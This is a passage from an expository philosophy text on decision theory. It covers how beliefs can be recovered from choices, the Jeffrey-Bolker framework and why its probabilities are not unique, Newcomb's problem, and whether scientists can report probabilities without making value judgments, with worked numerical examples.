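This only partly rescues the idea that choices reveal beliefs, because it assumes that the worth of a prize in a given state never depends on which act produced it. That assumption is weaker than Savage's, but choices cannot confirm it either. The range we recover may also reflect both caution and belief, as with Jill and Karl, whose different ranges led to the same bets. For an ordinary expected utility maximiser who cannot influence the state, we still have only one equation, so choices reveal least about the beliefs of the person who counts as rational under the theory. Baccelli calls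 the lack of a simple answer "an admission of failure" for the project of basing belief on choice.

### Measuring a belief through a proxy

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, found a way to identify beliefs from ordinary bets, even for expected utility maximisers who cannot influence the event. The person bets on a related question, the proxy, which they do not care about once they know whether the event has occurred.

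In his example, a neurological illness has left a man paralysed, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She would enjoy money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If we assumed that money was worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, we would conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery.

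Now suppose he takes part in a drug trial without knowing it. She knows that he had an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he got. We ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. We can check her answers with bets. For example, we could let her choose between a bet that pays a prize if he recovers and got the drug, and one that gives her a known chance of the same prize if he recovers. Both bets pay only if he recovers, so her choice can't depend on how likely he is to recover or how much more she would enjoy the money if he did.

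Suppose her answers are 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he does not. Let r be her overall probability that he will recover. Her answers must agree with the 50% chance that he got the drug:

0.80 × r + 0.40 × (1 − r) = 0.50

So r is 0.25, and we can work out her probability for every combination.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| He got the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| He got the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

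If he got the placebo, her probability that he recovers is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. The placebo does nothing, so her probability would have been the same without the trial. We would infer 90% from the insurance only because a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, in this deliberately extreme example.

The method depends on four assumptions. She must not care whether he had the drug once she knows his condition, which would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must accept the 50% figure. Some result, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. And she must think the drug makes a difference, since otherwise her two answers would be the same and any value of r would fit. Her bets can test the last assumption if the first is true, but they cannot confirm the other three.

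Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about another variable. If the trial is unsuitable, we could use a gene that half of all men carry and that is linked to recovery, or a favourable diagnosis from a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. Unlike Drèze's method, using a proxy can also reveal beliefs about something that has already happened.

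But small errors in her answers can greatly change the belief calculated from them. If she said 0.45 instead of 0.40 for the case in which he stays paralysed, r would fall to about 0.14 and her original belief would come out at about 6% instead of 10%. People often find conditional probabilities difficult, and Tsakas leaves the practical problems of measuring them for later work.

### Simply asking

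A much simpler method is to ask Mr Smith how likely he thinks his wife is to recover. Economists have generally preferred bets because they want the belief on which a person is prepared to act, and people lose nothing by answering a question inaccurately. Mr Smith might also say that his wife's chances are good to comfort her. Scoring rules, which pay people according to the accuracy of their stated probabilities, give them a reason to be careful, but the payments are usually in money, and the value of money to them may again depend on the state.

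The alternatives still rely on what people say. Karni and Schmeidler need answers about choices that nobody could face, and it is hard to see why Mr Smith's answer to such a question should be more reliable than his answer to "What are her chances?" Baccelli replies that the hypothetical answers are only part of the evidence. We use them to learn what money is worth to Mr Smith in each state, and then work out his probability from his real bets, so the result is still connected to how he acts. A plain statement of probability has no such connection, but we can compare it with the results of the other methods. If Mr Smith says "even odds", and his hypothetical choices and real bets together also give 1/2, we have much better evidence than any of these alone.

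### Is there a number to find?

These methods are useful only if the person has a definite belief to measure. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, assumes that they do. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether Democrats and Republicans really disagree about who will win an election, or only value money differently depending on the winner.

Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, is sceptical that there is a numerical measure of pure belief, free of any attitude to money. He thinks there are only rates at which people will bet. The downhearted husband would pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if his wife lives. Nau considers such rates good enough for statistics and decision analysis, not a failed attempt to measure something purer. Anyone who still wants a "true" probability must treat it as a primitive, not defined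 in terms of choice, and rely on what Nau calls "unsubstantiated verbal reports". He thought the same problem affected maxmin and Choquet expected utility, one of the claims Baccelli rejects.

A bookmaker needs to know Nau's betting rate, but Mrs Smith wants her husband's medical opinion. If he has seen a hundred such operations and half the patients died, he has a medical opinion however he bets.

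So far we have assumed that the person's beliefs obey the laws of probability and that they maximise expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) pointed out that if we do not assume expected utility, the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break those laws.

A formula from Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, gives an example. Replace each probability p with a degree of belief b:

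b = 1 / (1 − p) − 2

In the umbrella example, rain had a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4. The new degrees of belief are 0.5 and about −0.33, so one is negative and they don't add up to 1. But the walker could use a different decision rule, which weights each utility by 1 − 1 / (b + 2) instead of by the degree of belief b. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.4 again, so the walker still takes the umbrella and makes every other choice as before.

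Zynda suggests that only the features shared by all the descriptions of a person's beliefs that fit their preferences are real. On this view, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that they think it more likely by 0.5. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need to say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another to explain, for instance, why some choices between bets take no thought and others take a while. They also think that Zynda's view would prevent us from saying that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

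Savage's coin tosses suggest that Zynda can recover more than this. Suppose ten tickets are equally likely to be drawn. Ann thinks rain is as likely as drawing a ticket from any given six, and Ben thinks it is as likely as drawing one from any given three. Every description of their beliefs that Zynda allows will preserve these comparisons of likelihood. From them we can infer that Ann is more confident than Ben, and by how much, but not whether anything in Ann's mind has the size 0.6.

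### Representation and reality

Meacham and Weisberg have a more general objection to inferring a person's psychology from a representation theorem. The theorem proves that we can describe someone who obeys the axioms as maximising expected utility, but that description may not match the person's actual beliefs and desires. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but acquired the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. The theorem would give him the same probabilities and utilities as before, and neither would match his new beliefs and desires.

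We can move from the description to the mind only if we also claim that the theorem's probability and utility *are* the person's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this claim is either unsupported or uninteresting. If it is about real people, the evidence is against it. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. The choices people make in Allais's problem are another example, and other theories predict such behaviour better. If the claim is only about people who obey all the axioms, we have never studied such people and do not know how they would think.

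If we instead *define* belief and desire as whatever the theorem produces, most people have neither, because they violate the axioms, and anyone who does have them maximises expected utility by definition. Telling people that they ought to maximise expected utility would then be pointless.

The same gap affects the argument that rational people must maximise expected utility because rational preferences obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man who wants nothing more than to drink the fine whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. His behaviour might fit the axioms, since we can describe him as someone who disapproves of drink, but it would still be a poor way to get what he wants.

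### Explaining a person as a whole

Defenders of a close link between belief and action can accept much of this and still reply that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever best explains their conduct as a whole. On this view, bets are one kind of evidence among many, and the theorem does not define anyone's beliefs. Zynda similarly says that considerations such as simplicity could help identify which description is true.

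Bets alone can't settle what the downhearted husband believes, because his double makes all the same ones. Meacham and Weisberg themselves stress that beliefs are connected to perception, memory, fear and anger as well as to preference. We could ask what Mr Smith has read about the operation, what he tells other patients about it, whether news of a death surprises him, and whether he lies awake. If he knows that half of such patients die, the simplest explanation of his bets is that he believes the figure and expects to enjoy money less as a widower. To defend the other description, we would have to explain why an experienced surgeon had ignored the evidence.

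On this reply, whether someone has a definite belief is a matter of degree. Mr Smith's training, words and worries may all point to a probability close to 1/2. But someone who has just seen a poster about cydophines and abordites has no relevant memories, habits or expectations, so many numbers would explain their behaviour equally well. If belief is whatever best explains conduct, this person has no hidden number that a better method could find.

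The reply also doesn't guarantee that expected utility theory will be the best explanation. If a theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes explains someone's behavior better, we should use that theory to work out what they believe, as we did with Gail.

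## What happens when an act changes how likely the states are?

A student must decide whether to study for an exam. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her these utilities:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had fun than studied, so she concludes that she should not study. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, because it relies on one act being better than the other in every state.

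Her mistake is to treat the result as settled before she chooses. Suppose she thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected utilities are then:

- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study. Studying lowers her utility by 4 units if she passes and 6 if she fails, but it raises her chance of passing by 70 percentage points, and passing is worth at least 7 units more than failing.

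Drèze used this kind of influence to find out what a sailor believed. But it is a problem for Savage's formula, because the formula gives each state the same probability under every act, and the probability of passing differs between the two rows of this table.

### States that no act can influence

Savage's remedy is to choose different states. The student can't influence how her result *depends* on studying, so we can use that as the state. Suppose she is sure that studying could not make her fail. Three states remain:

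| | She passes either way (0.2) | She passes only if she studies (0.7) | She fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Having fun is no longer better in every column, because studying is better in the middle one. The expected utilities are still 0.1 and −0.6.

Unlike the first table, this one requires the student to have an opinion about what would happen under each act, and there may not always be a fact about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin that nobody tosses. It may be neither true nor false that the coin would have landed heads. If the exam result depends partly on chance, the student would have to describe the states in more detail, perhaps down to which questions come up and how well she sleeps.

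Savage's theorem also requires her to rank a constant act under which she passes in every state, even the one where she fails whatever she does.

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) lists three conditions that a decision table must meet before we can use Savage's theory. Each act must have a definite consequence in each state, the worth of a consequence must not depend on the state or the act, and the probability of a state must not depend on the act. We can often meet any one of these conditions, but rough descriptions of the consequences make the first easier to meet and the second harder.

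Bradley's example is health insurance. Someone with insurance may take less care of their health, so "good health" and "poor health" cannot serve as states. We would have to replace them with the genetic, environmental and other factors that link buying insurance to falling ill. Money may also be worth more or less to someone who is ill, so "a reduced income" cannot serve as a consequence until we also specify what help the person would get from family, charities and the state. He doubts people can usually do this.

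### Everything is a proposition

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the need for special states in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, such as "I study", "it rains" and "I pass". Bradley points out that rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances. Jeffrey's theory treats rain the same way for both.

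Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability V, which represents how much the person would welcome the news that it is true. Choosing an act means making a proposition true. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

"I study" is the same proposition as "I study and pass, or I study and fail". Its desirability is therefore the average of 1 and −8, weighted by how likely the student is to pass or fail if she studies, which gives 0.1 again. Because the averaging rule already uses probabilities that depend on the act, she can use the original table.

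She can also divide the possibilities in any other way, coarse or fine, and get the same answer. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) considers this property essential to any theory of choice, because people always face what Savage called small worlds. Savage's own formula is reliable only when the states settle everything the person cares about.

Jeffrey's theory also avoids Savage's impossible acts. In Aumann's example of a man whose wife must have a dangerous operation, Savage needed a prize of "$100 and my wife is alive" that could occur even if the operation killed her. Jeffrey would ask the husband to rank only propositions that he thinks could be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay in defence of Jeffrey's framework, gives a more extreme example of an act Savage's theory requires, one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack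 if it does not. The essay also favours Jeffrey's theory because it treats acts as propositions like any others, so people can have beliefs about their own future acts. Some philosophers deny that people can sensibly assign probabilities to acts they are still considering. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz as defenders of such probabilities.

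In this framework desires already depend on beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's own examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer might get cramp, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think cramp is. How bad a swim with cramp would be depends on how likely they think they are to drown. If every proposition divides further like this, no consequence has a value that is independent of belief. Broome thinks this is a strong but not conclusive objection to pure consequences, because a complete possible world, with every detail settled, might qualify as one.

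### Bolker's axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out what a person's preferences must be like for Jeffrey's P and V to exist. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) explained the result to philosophers. Some familiar axioms require that the person can rank all propositions except the impossible one, and that the ranking is transitive and continuous. Bolker also assumed that every possible proposition divides into smaller possible ones, much as Savage assumed that events do, which excludes complete possible worlds.

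If A and B are incompatible, the averaging axiom requires "A or B" to rank between them. Someone who would rather hear from a friend than from the bank should find the news "it is the friend or the bank" worse than "it is the friend" but better than "it is the bank". Broome notes that this axiom is much weaker than the independence axiom. Independence applies to mixtures in any proportion, whereas "A or B" weights A and B only by the probabilities they already have.

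The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose Nora expects exactly one visitor. She would welcome her aunt and uncle equally, and a tax inspector less. We ask her whether "my aunt or the inspector" is better news than "my uncle or the inspector". If she thinks her aunt is more likely to come than her uncle, the first is better news, because the inspector makes up a smaller share of its probability. If the two are equally good news, she must think her aunt and uncle are equally likely to come. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for any third visitor who is more or less welcome than her aunt and uncle.

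This test plays the same role in Jeffrey's theory as P4 does in Savage's. P4 requires the choice between two bets to be the same whatever the prize. Broome objects that, in both theories, we can explain why the test works only by assuming that people average utilities by probability, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish.

### Two sets of beliefs for one set of preferences

Bolker proved that preferences satisfying his axioms have a P and a V that obey the averaging rule. He also proved that there is usually more than one such pair. If P and V fit a person's preferences, so do:

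P′ = P × (cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that V′ rises with V and the ranking stays the same. Second, cV + d must be positive for every proposition, so that no probability is zero or negative. Third, cV + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

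The averaging rule still holds because it requires only that probability, and probability times desirability, add up over incompatible propositions. The new probability is cPV + dP, and the new product is aPV + bP. Both are linear combinations of the old quantities, so they add up too.

If c is 0, then d must be 1, and we can change only the zero and unit of utility, as usual. A nonzero c also changes the probabilities.

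Suppose Mona has applied to drama school and cares only about whether she gets in. Call getting in A and being rejected B. One description of her gives each a probability of 1/2, with V(A) = 1 and V(B) = −1. If we set c = 1/2, a = d = 1 and b = 0, we get another:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: she gets in | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| B: she is rejected | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

For example, P′(A) = 1/2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1) = 3/4 and V′(A) = 1 / (3/2) = 2/3. The conditions hold, since ad − bc is 1 and cV + d is never less than 1/2. On the first description she thinks her chances are even, while on the second she is fairly confident but would take rejection much harder. Both descriptions give her overall prospects a desirability of 0 and rank all propositions in the same order.

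She prefers one piece of news to another if it raises her odds of getting in by a larger factor, so her preferences reveal how strongly she thinks each fact bears on the result, but not what odds she started with. As c varies between −1 and 1, her probability of getting in takes every value between 0 and 1. Watching her preferences change as she learns more wouldn't reveal her starting odds either, because both descriptions predict the same changes.

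The same freedom can make an act look like evidence about a state. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain was 0.6 whether or not the walker took the umbrella. Suppose he is equally likely to take it or leave it, and set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.55. The results are:

| | Original description | New description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain if he takes the umbrella | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of rain if he leaves it | 0.60 | 0.35 |
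| Desirability of taking it | 5 | 4.76 |
| Desirability of leaving it | 4 | 4.21 |

The walker takes the umbrella under both descriptions, but under the second he regards leaving it at home as a sign of dry weather. Savage required the states to be independent of the acts, but we cannot determine from the walker's preferences among propositions whether he thinks they are independent.

In the two-line proof in Mr Smith's case, we could multiply each state's probability by its own factor. Jeffrey's theory is more restrictive, because the factor must be cV + d, with the same c and d for every proposition. Once we fix the zero and unit of desirability, we can choose only c. Propositions that are neither good nor bad news also keep their probabilities. For Mona, V is 0 for "this fair coin will land heads", so its factor is 1 and its probability stays at 1/2. Ramsey used ethically neutral propositions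 for a similar reason.

The descriptions can disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely, if the person cares about those propositions. Mona thinks acceptance and rejection equally likely on one description but not on the other. Steele and Stefánsson explain that this kind of disagreement is unavoidable because, by a theorem of C. Villegas, two probability functions that put all of Bolker's propositions in the same order of likelihood must be identical. Zynda's alternative descriptions, by contrast, agreed about the order.

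### What follows from the lack of a unique answer?

One conclusion, which a diagram makes tempting, is that probability and utility are inseparable parts of a single thing. In the diagram, each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal distance is its probability and whose vertical distance is its probability times its desirability. If A and B are mutually exclusive, the arrow for "A or B" is the arrow for A followed by the arrow for B. The person prefers the proposition with the steeper arrow. Bolker's transformations amount to redrawing the axes. The ranking alone doesn't determine which axes are right, so it doesn't determine how to separate belief from desire.

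But the diagram contains only preferences, so it is not surprising that we cannot recover a unique belief from it, and labeling the horizontal distance "probability" does not show that it is one. Someone who grounds probability in rules for reasoning from evidence would use those rules to fix the horizontal axis before considering what anyone wants.

Following Bolker and Jeffrey, Broome explains that rivals to Jeffrey's theory yield a unique probability because they use more preferences as evidence, including preferences about gambles that nobody could arrange, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. On this view, Jeffrey's theory doesn't yield a unique probability because it avoids such gambles.

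Joyce criticizes the rivals more harshly, calling their route to uniqueness "mostly smoke and mirrors". To compare the probabilities of two events, they need two equally good prospects, one for if the first event occurs and the other for if the second does. When one event is wonderful and the other terrible, there may be no believable pair.

He also argues that preferences *should not* determine beliefs. If they did, someone with mild preferences could not judge whether a very good event was more likely than a very bad one, but could gain that ability just by caring more. A Buddhist who has given up all desire can still think some events unlikely. This argument supports separating belief from desire, but accepting it means giving up on finding both from preferences alone.

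### Getting a single probability back

The probability is unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. For any c other than 0, some proposition is then good or bad enough to make cV + d negative, which breaks the second condition. In Mona's case, c = 1/2 would fail if any proposition had a desirability of −2 or less.

It is doubtful whether anyone's desires are like this. Joyce thinks a rational person's desires never are, partly because of the St Petersburg paradox. The paradox involves a gamble whose prizes double in utility each time their probability halves, which gives the gamble infinite expected utility. Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory does not have to admit such a gamble, because it does not let people freely assign prizes to probabilities. But he also says nobody has explained in intuitive terms what makes a person's preferences unlimited in both directions.

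The other solution is to begin with two rankings, one of preference and one of confidence. Joyce requires the confidence ranking to obey rules that de Finetti had proposed. One of these, which Savage derived from P2, is that if two events are each incompatible with a third, adding the third to both does not change which is more likely. Joyce adds a continuity condition and two conditions connecting the rankings, and proves that exactly one probability fits both.

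In Mona's case, a single comparison is enough to tell which description is correct. The probability of heads is 1/2 on every description. If she is exactly as confident of getting in as of heads, then P′(A) = 1/2 × (1 + c) must also be 1/2, so c is 0 and the first description is correct. We have to get the comparison from something other than her ranking of propositions, such as what she says or what she knows about the school's admissions.

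Bradley builds on the theorems of Bolker and Joyce by adding conditionals, such as "if I study, I will pass", to the propositions a person ranks. This lets him bring back acts like Savage's without requiring the worth of a consequence to be the same in every state. Joyce had criticised Bradley's earlier theorem, from 1999, which also used conditionals to get a unique probability. That theorem assumed that for any X and Y, some further fact Z would make "Y and Z" exactly as good as X. If X is a pleasant picnic and Y is the death of a friend, it is hard to think of a suitable Z.

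### Evidence or cause?

Jeffrey weighted each state by its probability conditional on the act, P(state and act) / P(act). This is the right weight for the exam, because studying is correlated with passing and also helps cause it. But an act can be evidence for a state without affecting it.

Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb in 1960, separates the two. You may take a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box containing £1,000. Yesterday a predictor put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose you are 95% confident that she has predicted correctly, whichever you choose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out the expected amounts with conditional probabilities:

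- Take only the closed box: 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000
- Take both: 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000

Evidential decision theory uses these probabilities, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way you get £1,000 more. Causal theorists hold that the dominance reasoning that misled the student is sound here, because your choice cannot affect the state.

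Causal theorists have proposed several replacements for the conditional probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter using the probability of the statement "if I did this act, the state would hold". David Lewis later used the probabilities of hypotheses that fully specify how the things a person cares about depend on their acts. The student's three states, such as "she passes only if she studies", are simple hypotheses of this kind, so Lewis's version generalises Savage's remedy and restores a probability that does not vary with the act.

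Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so almost always leave with a million. Causal theorists reply that these people were offered better boxes, and that a friend who could see inside the closed box would always tell you to take both.

Broome gives a more realistic example, in which a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply. If the public expects no expansion, expanding raises employment and holding back changes nothing. If the public expects expansion, expanding causes inflation and holding back causes a depression. Expanding is better in both cases, but the public will probably have predicted whatever the government does, so the likely results are inflation if it expands and no change if it holds back. Jeffrey's rule therefore favours holding back. Broome accepts that this may be the wrong decision, but argues that holding back would still be *better*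 in a natural sense. He therefore recommends Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good things are, even if it fails as an account of what to do.

Jeffrey himself came to question whether Newcomb problems are real decisions, arguing in the later chapter *Decision* that they supply too many probabilities. Suppose that 95% of predictions are correct for each choice, and that 95% of the people who find a million have taken one box. Together, these figures imply that the chance of taking one box is exactly 1/2. In a real decision, that chance should move towards 0 or 1 as the person makes up their mind. But the usual story gives only the first figure, and the calculation of £950,000 and £51,000 does not use the second.

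Joyce agrees with the causal theorists about what to choose but thinks they still need Jeffrey's averaging rule. In his view, both theories evaluate an act by supposing that the person performs it and then averaging desirability by that rule. The evidential theorist reasons as if she had learned that the act was done, while the causal theorist asks what would happen if it were done, and so treats the contents of the closed box as fixed.

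## Can a scientist report a probability and leave the values to others?

In science and government, one person often estimates a probability and another decides what to do about it. A toxicologist can say how likely a drug is to be harmful, and a regulator can weigh the harm. If belief and desire are separate, this division of labour should work. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot leave the values to others, because they need value judgments to reach any conclusion.

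Rudner argued that scientific method itself requires value judgments, because scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough, and how probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Others had already argued that science involves values because people choose which problems to study and bring their biases into the laboratory. The usual reply was that such choices come before the scientific work and such biases spoil it, so neither belongs to scientific method.

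Statisticians face this choice when they pick a significance level. A test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty. According to a textbook Rudner quoted, the customary levels had no rigid theoretical justification. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be, before exploding the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

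### The physician and the veterinarian

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. We cannot say how bad it would be to wrongly accept the hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus, because that depends on what the vaccine is for. Suppose tests give the hypothesis a probability of 0.999. A physician thinks that giving a child contaminated vaccine is 10,000 times as bad as throwing away a good dose, so her decision threshold is about 0.9999 and she should not use the batch. A veterinarian who wants to inoculate monkeys thinks the mistake is only 100 times as bad, so his threshold is about 0.99 and he should use it.

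A scientist misleads the physician by accepting the hypothesis and the veterinarian by rejecting it. Adopting the strictest standard would not help, because the veterinarian would then throw away vaccine he ought to use. The difficulty is worse for a law of nature, which bears on countless decisions with different stakes. If the scientist instead reports a probability of 0.999, the physician and the veterinarian can each make the right choice.

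People can act on a hypothesis without accepting it as certain, even when the action is all or nothing. Someone who skates on a frozen lake cannot arrange to fall only part way in if the ice breaks. Jeffrey compared the skater to a bettor at a racetrack, who has to take or leave the odds on offer. If the skater is 80% sure that the ice will hold, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, skating has a higher expected utility than staying off the ice.

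Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and even then it would be hard to put into practice. It also differs from ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability. He said these difficulties could not save Rudner's view, even if they were fatal to his own.

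### Is reporting a probability also a decision?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.999 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.999. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view.

Rudner's objection is weak as an argument about belief, because the skater can be 80% sure the ice will hold without first accepting the claim "I am 80% sure". But publishing a probability is an act, and somebody has to decide when to stop checking the number. The stakes are a good reason to check an estimate about a vaccine more carefully than one about a belt buckle. They affect how much work goes into the estimate, but they need not raise or lower it.

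Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. She completes his second argument by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions, and generalises his assumption about the form scientists' reports must take. That form can matter a great deal. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. An adviser whose estimate is only "somewhere around 90%" must choose one of these phrases, and it seems reasonable to consider whether overstating or understating the danger would do more harm.

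Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts that philosophers had tried to protect science by letting values influence how scientists discover ideas but not how they justify them. She reports that values could not be completely excluded even from justification. In 2000 she argued that inductive risk arises well before the final conclusion. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours, and experts counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides.

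Jeffrey's answer could in principle apply to the slides. A pathologist could record a 60% probability of a tumour, and a statistician could use that probability in the analysis. But a study may involve thousands of such judgements, including which animals to exclude and which model to fit, and nobody attaches a probability to all of them. A reader who sees only the final result cannot undo them. Publishing the slides helps, because people with different values can then count the tumours again.

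### Believing something outright

Some philosophers make a claim like Rudner's about ordinary belief. Suppose Priya is 95% sure that her bank opens on Saturdays. It is Friday, she has a cheque to pay in, and queueing today would reduce her utility by 1. If paying it in late would reduce her utility by 2, waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so she should go home. If her rent depends on the cheque and being late would reduce her utility by 100, the expected loss is 5 and she should queue.

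The example comes from the philosopher Keith DeRose. Many people say that Priya knows the bank will be open in the first case but not in the second, although her evidence is the same in both. Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and Jason Stanley have argued that the stakes can affect whether someone knows something, and a similar argument applies to whether she may believe it outright.

The usual reply is that Priya's degree of belief is 0.95 in both cases. In 2005 Brian Weatherson proposed that to believe something outright is, roughly, to be confident enough that treating it as certain would not change any choice one faces. On this account, higher stakes can end Priya's outright belief without making a closed bank seem any more likely to her. Expected utility theory uses only the degree of belief, so probability can stay separate from utility even if stakes affect outright belief.

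### Inference or decision?

Statisticians have had a similar dispute about their own subject. Wald treated statistical problems as decisions, an approach that Giocoli traces to William Gosset ("Student").

The approach proved useful during the Second World War. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that statisticians wanted to fire thousands of shells to compare two methods, when an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred that one was better. Wald responded with a test in which the experimenter checks the results after every shot and then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or fires again. It controls the risk of error as well as the standard tests do, but uses fewer shells on average.

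Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of the time, opposed this view. He wrote in 1955 that in inductive inference "we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments", and he did not assume that anyone could evaluate the consequences of such errors.

Savage rejected Fisher's view that science and economics need different kinds of statistics. But in his 1959 lecture in London, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), he said that losses become relatively uninteresting once people take subjective probability seriously. He reasoned that every decision problem then has the same solution: maximise expected income using one's current probabilities. The statistician can therefore concentrate on calculating those probabilities, much as Jeffrey recommended.

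Jeffrey's recommendation leaves open whose probability the scientist should report. Savage's lecture suggests one way to avoid the question. Suppose a biologist finds 6 red-eyed flies in a random sample of 100. If λ is the share of red-eyed flies in the population, the probability of this result is proportional to:

λ⁶ × (1 − λ)⁹⁴

Statisticians call this function of λ the *likelihood*. Savage argued that it contains all the evidence from the experiment. It is the same whether the biologist planned to examine 100 flies or to stop at the sixth red-eyed one, although many standard methods treat the two plans differently. A scientist could report the likelihood and let readers supply their own prior probabilities and losses.

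Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?*, objected that a likelihood is not enough, because somebody must still use it to choose the next experiment. He also thought it "lame" for scientists to announce conclusions that depend on their personal priors, but he accepted that formal decision theory may be useless to a scientist who cannot list the possible hypotheses in advance. Kiefer is right that research serves later decisions, but this is also a reason to keep any one person's losses out of the report, since different readers will use it to make different decisions.

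### Rubin's weights

The statistician Herman Rubin found that rational behaviour may not reveal a prior. He dates the result to 1947 in *Prior Bayes* (Rubin 2011), although he published his full axioms only in 1987.

As Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, explains, Rubin begins with the actions a person would choose from any given set, and lets the person mix actions at random. His first axioms yield a separate utility function for each state. With a counterpart of the sure-thing principle, they also imply that the person ranks actions by a weighted sum when the state is unknown:

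U(action) = Σ w(s) × u_s(action)

The weights w(s) need not be probabilities, because each state's utility function has an arbitrary unit. We could describe the downhearted Mr Smith as an optimist because we were free to choose these units. Rubin compared adding utilities across states to adding the utilities of different people, which also have no common unit.

For a statistician, the weight on a state combines the prior with the scale of the losses there. Suppose all the grain in a shipment came from one silo, so the contaminated share is either 0 or 1. After some tests, an inspector gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. She must report an estimate a of the share, and the loss is the square of her error, but an error counts three times as much if the grain is contaminated. Her expected loss is:

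0.5 × a² + 0.5 × 3 × (1 − a)²

This is lowest when a = 3 × (1 − a), so her best estimate is 0.75. A second inspector weights all errors equally but gives contamination a probability of 0.75. His expected loss is:

0.25 × a² + 0.75 × (1 − a)²

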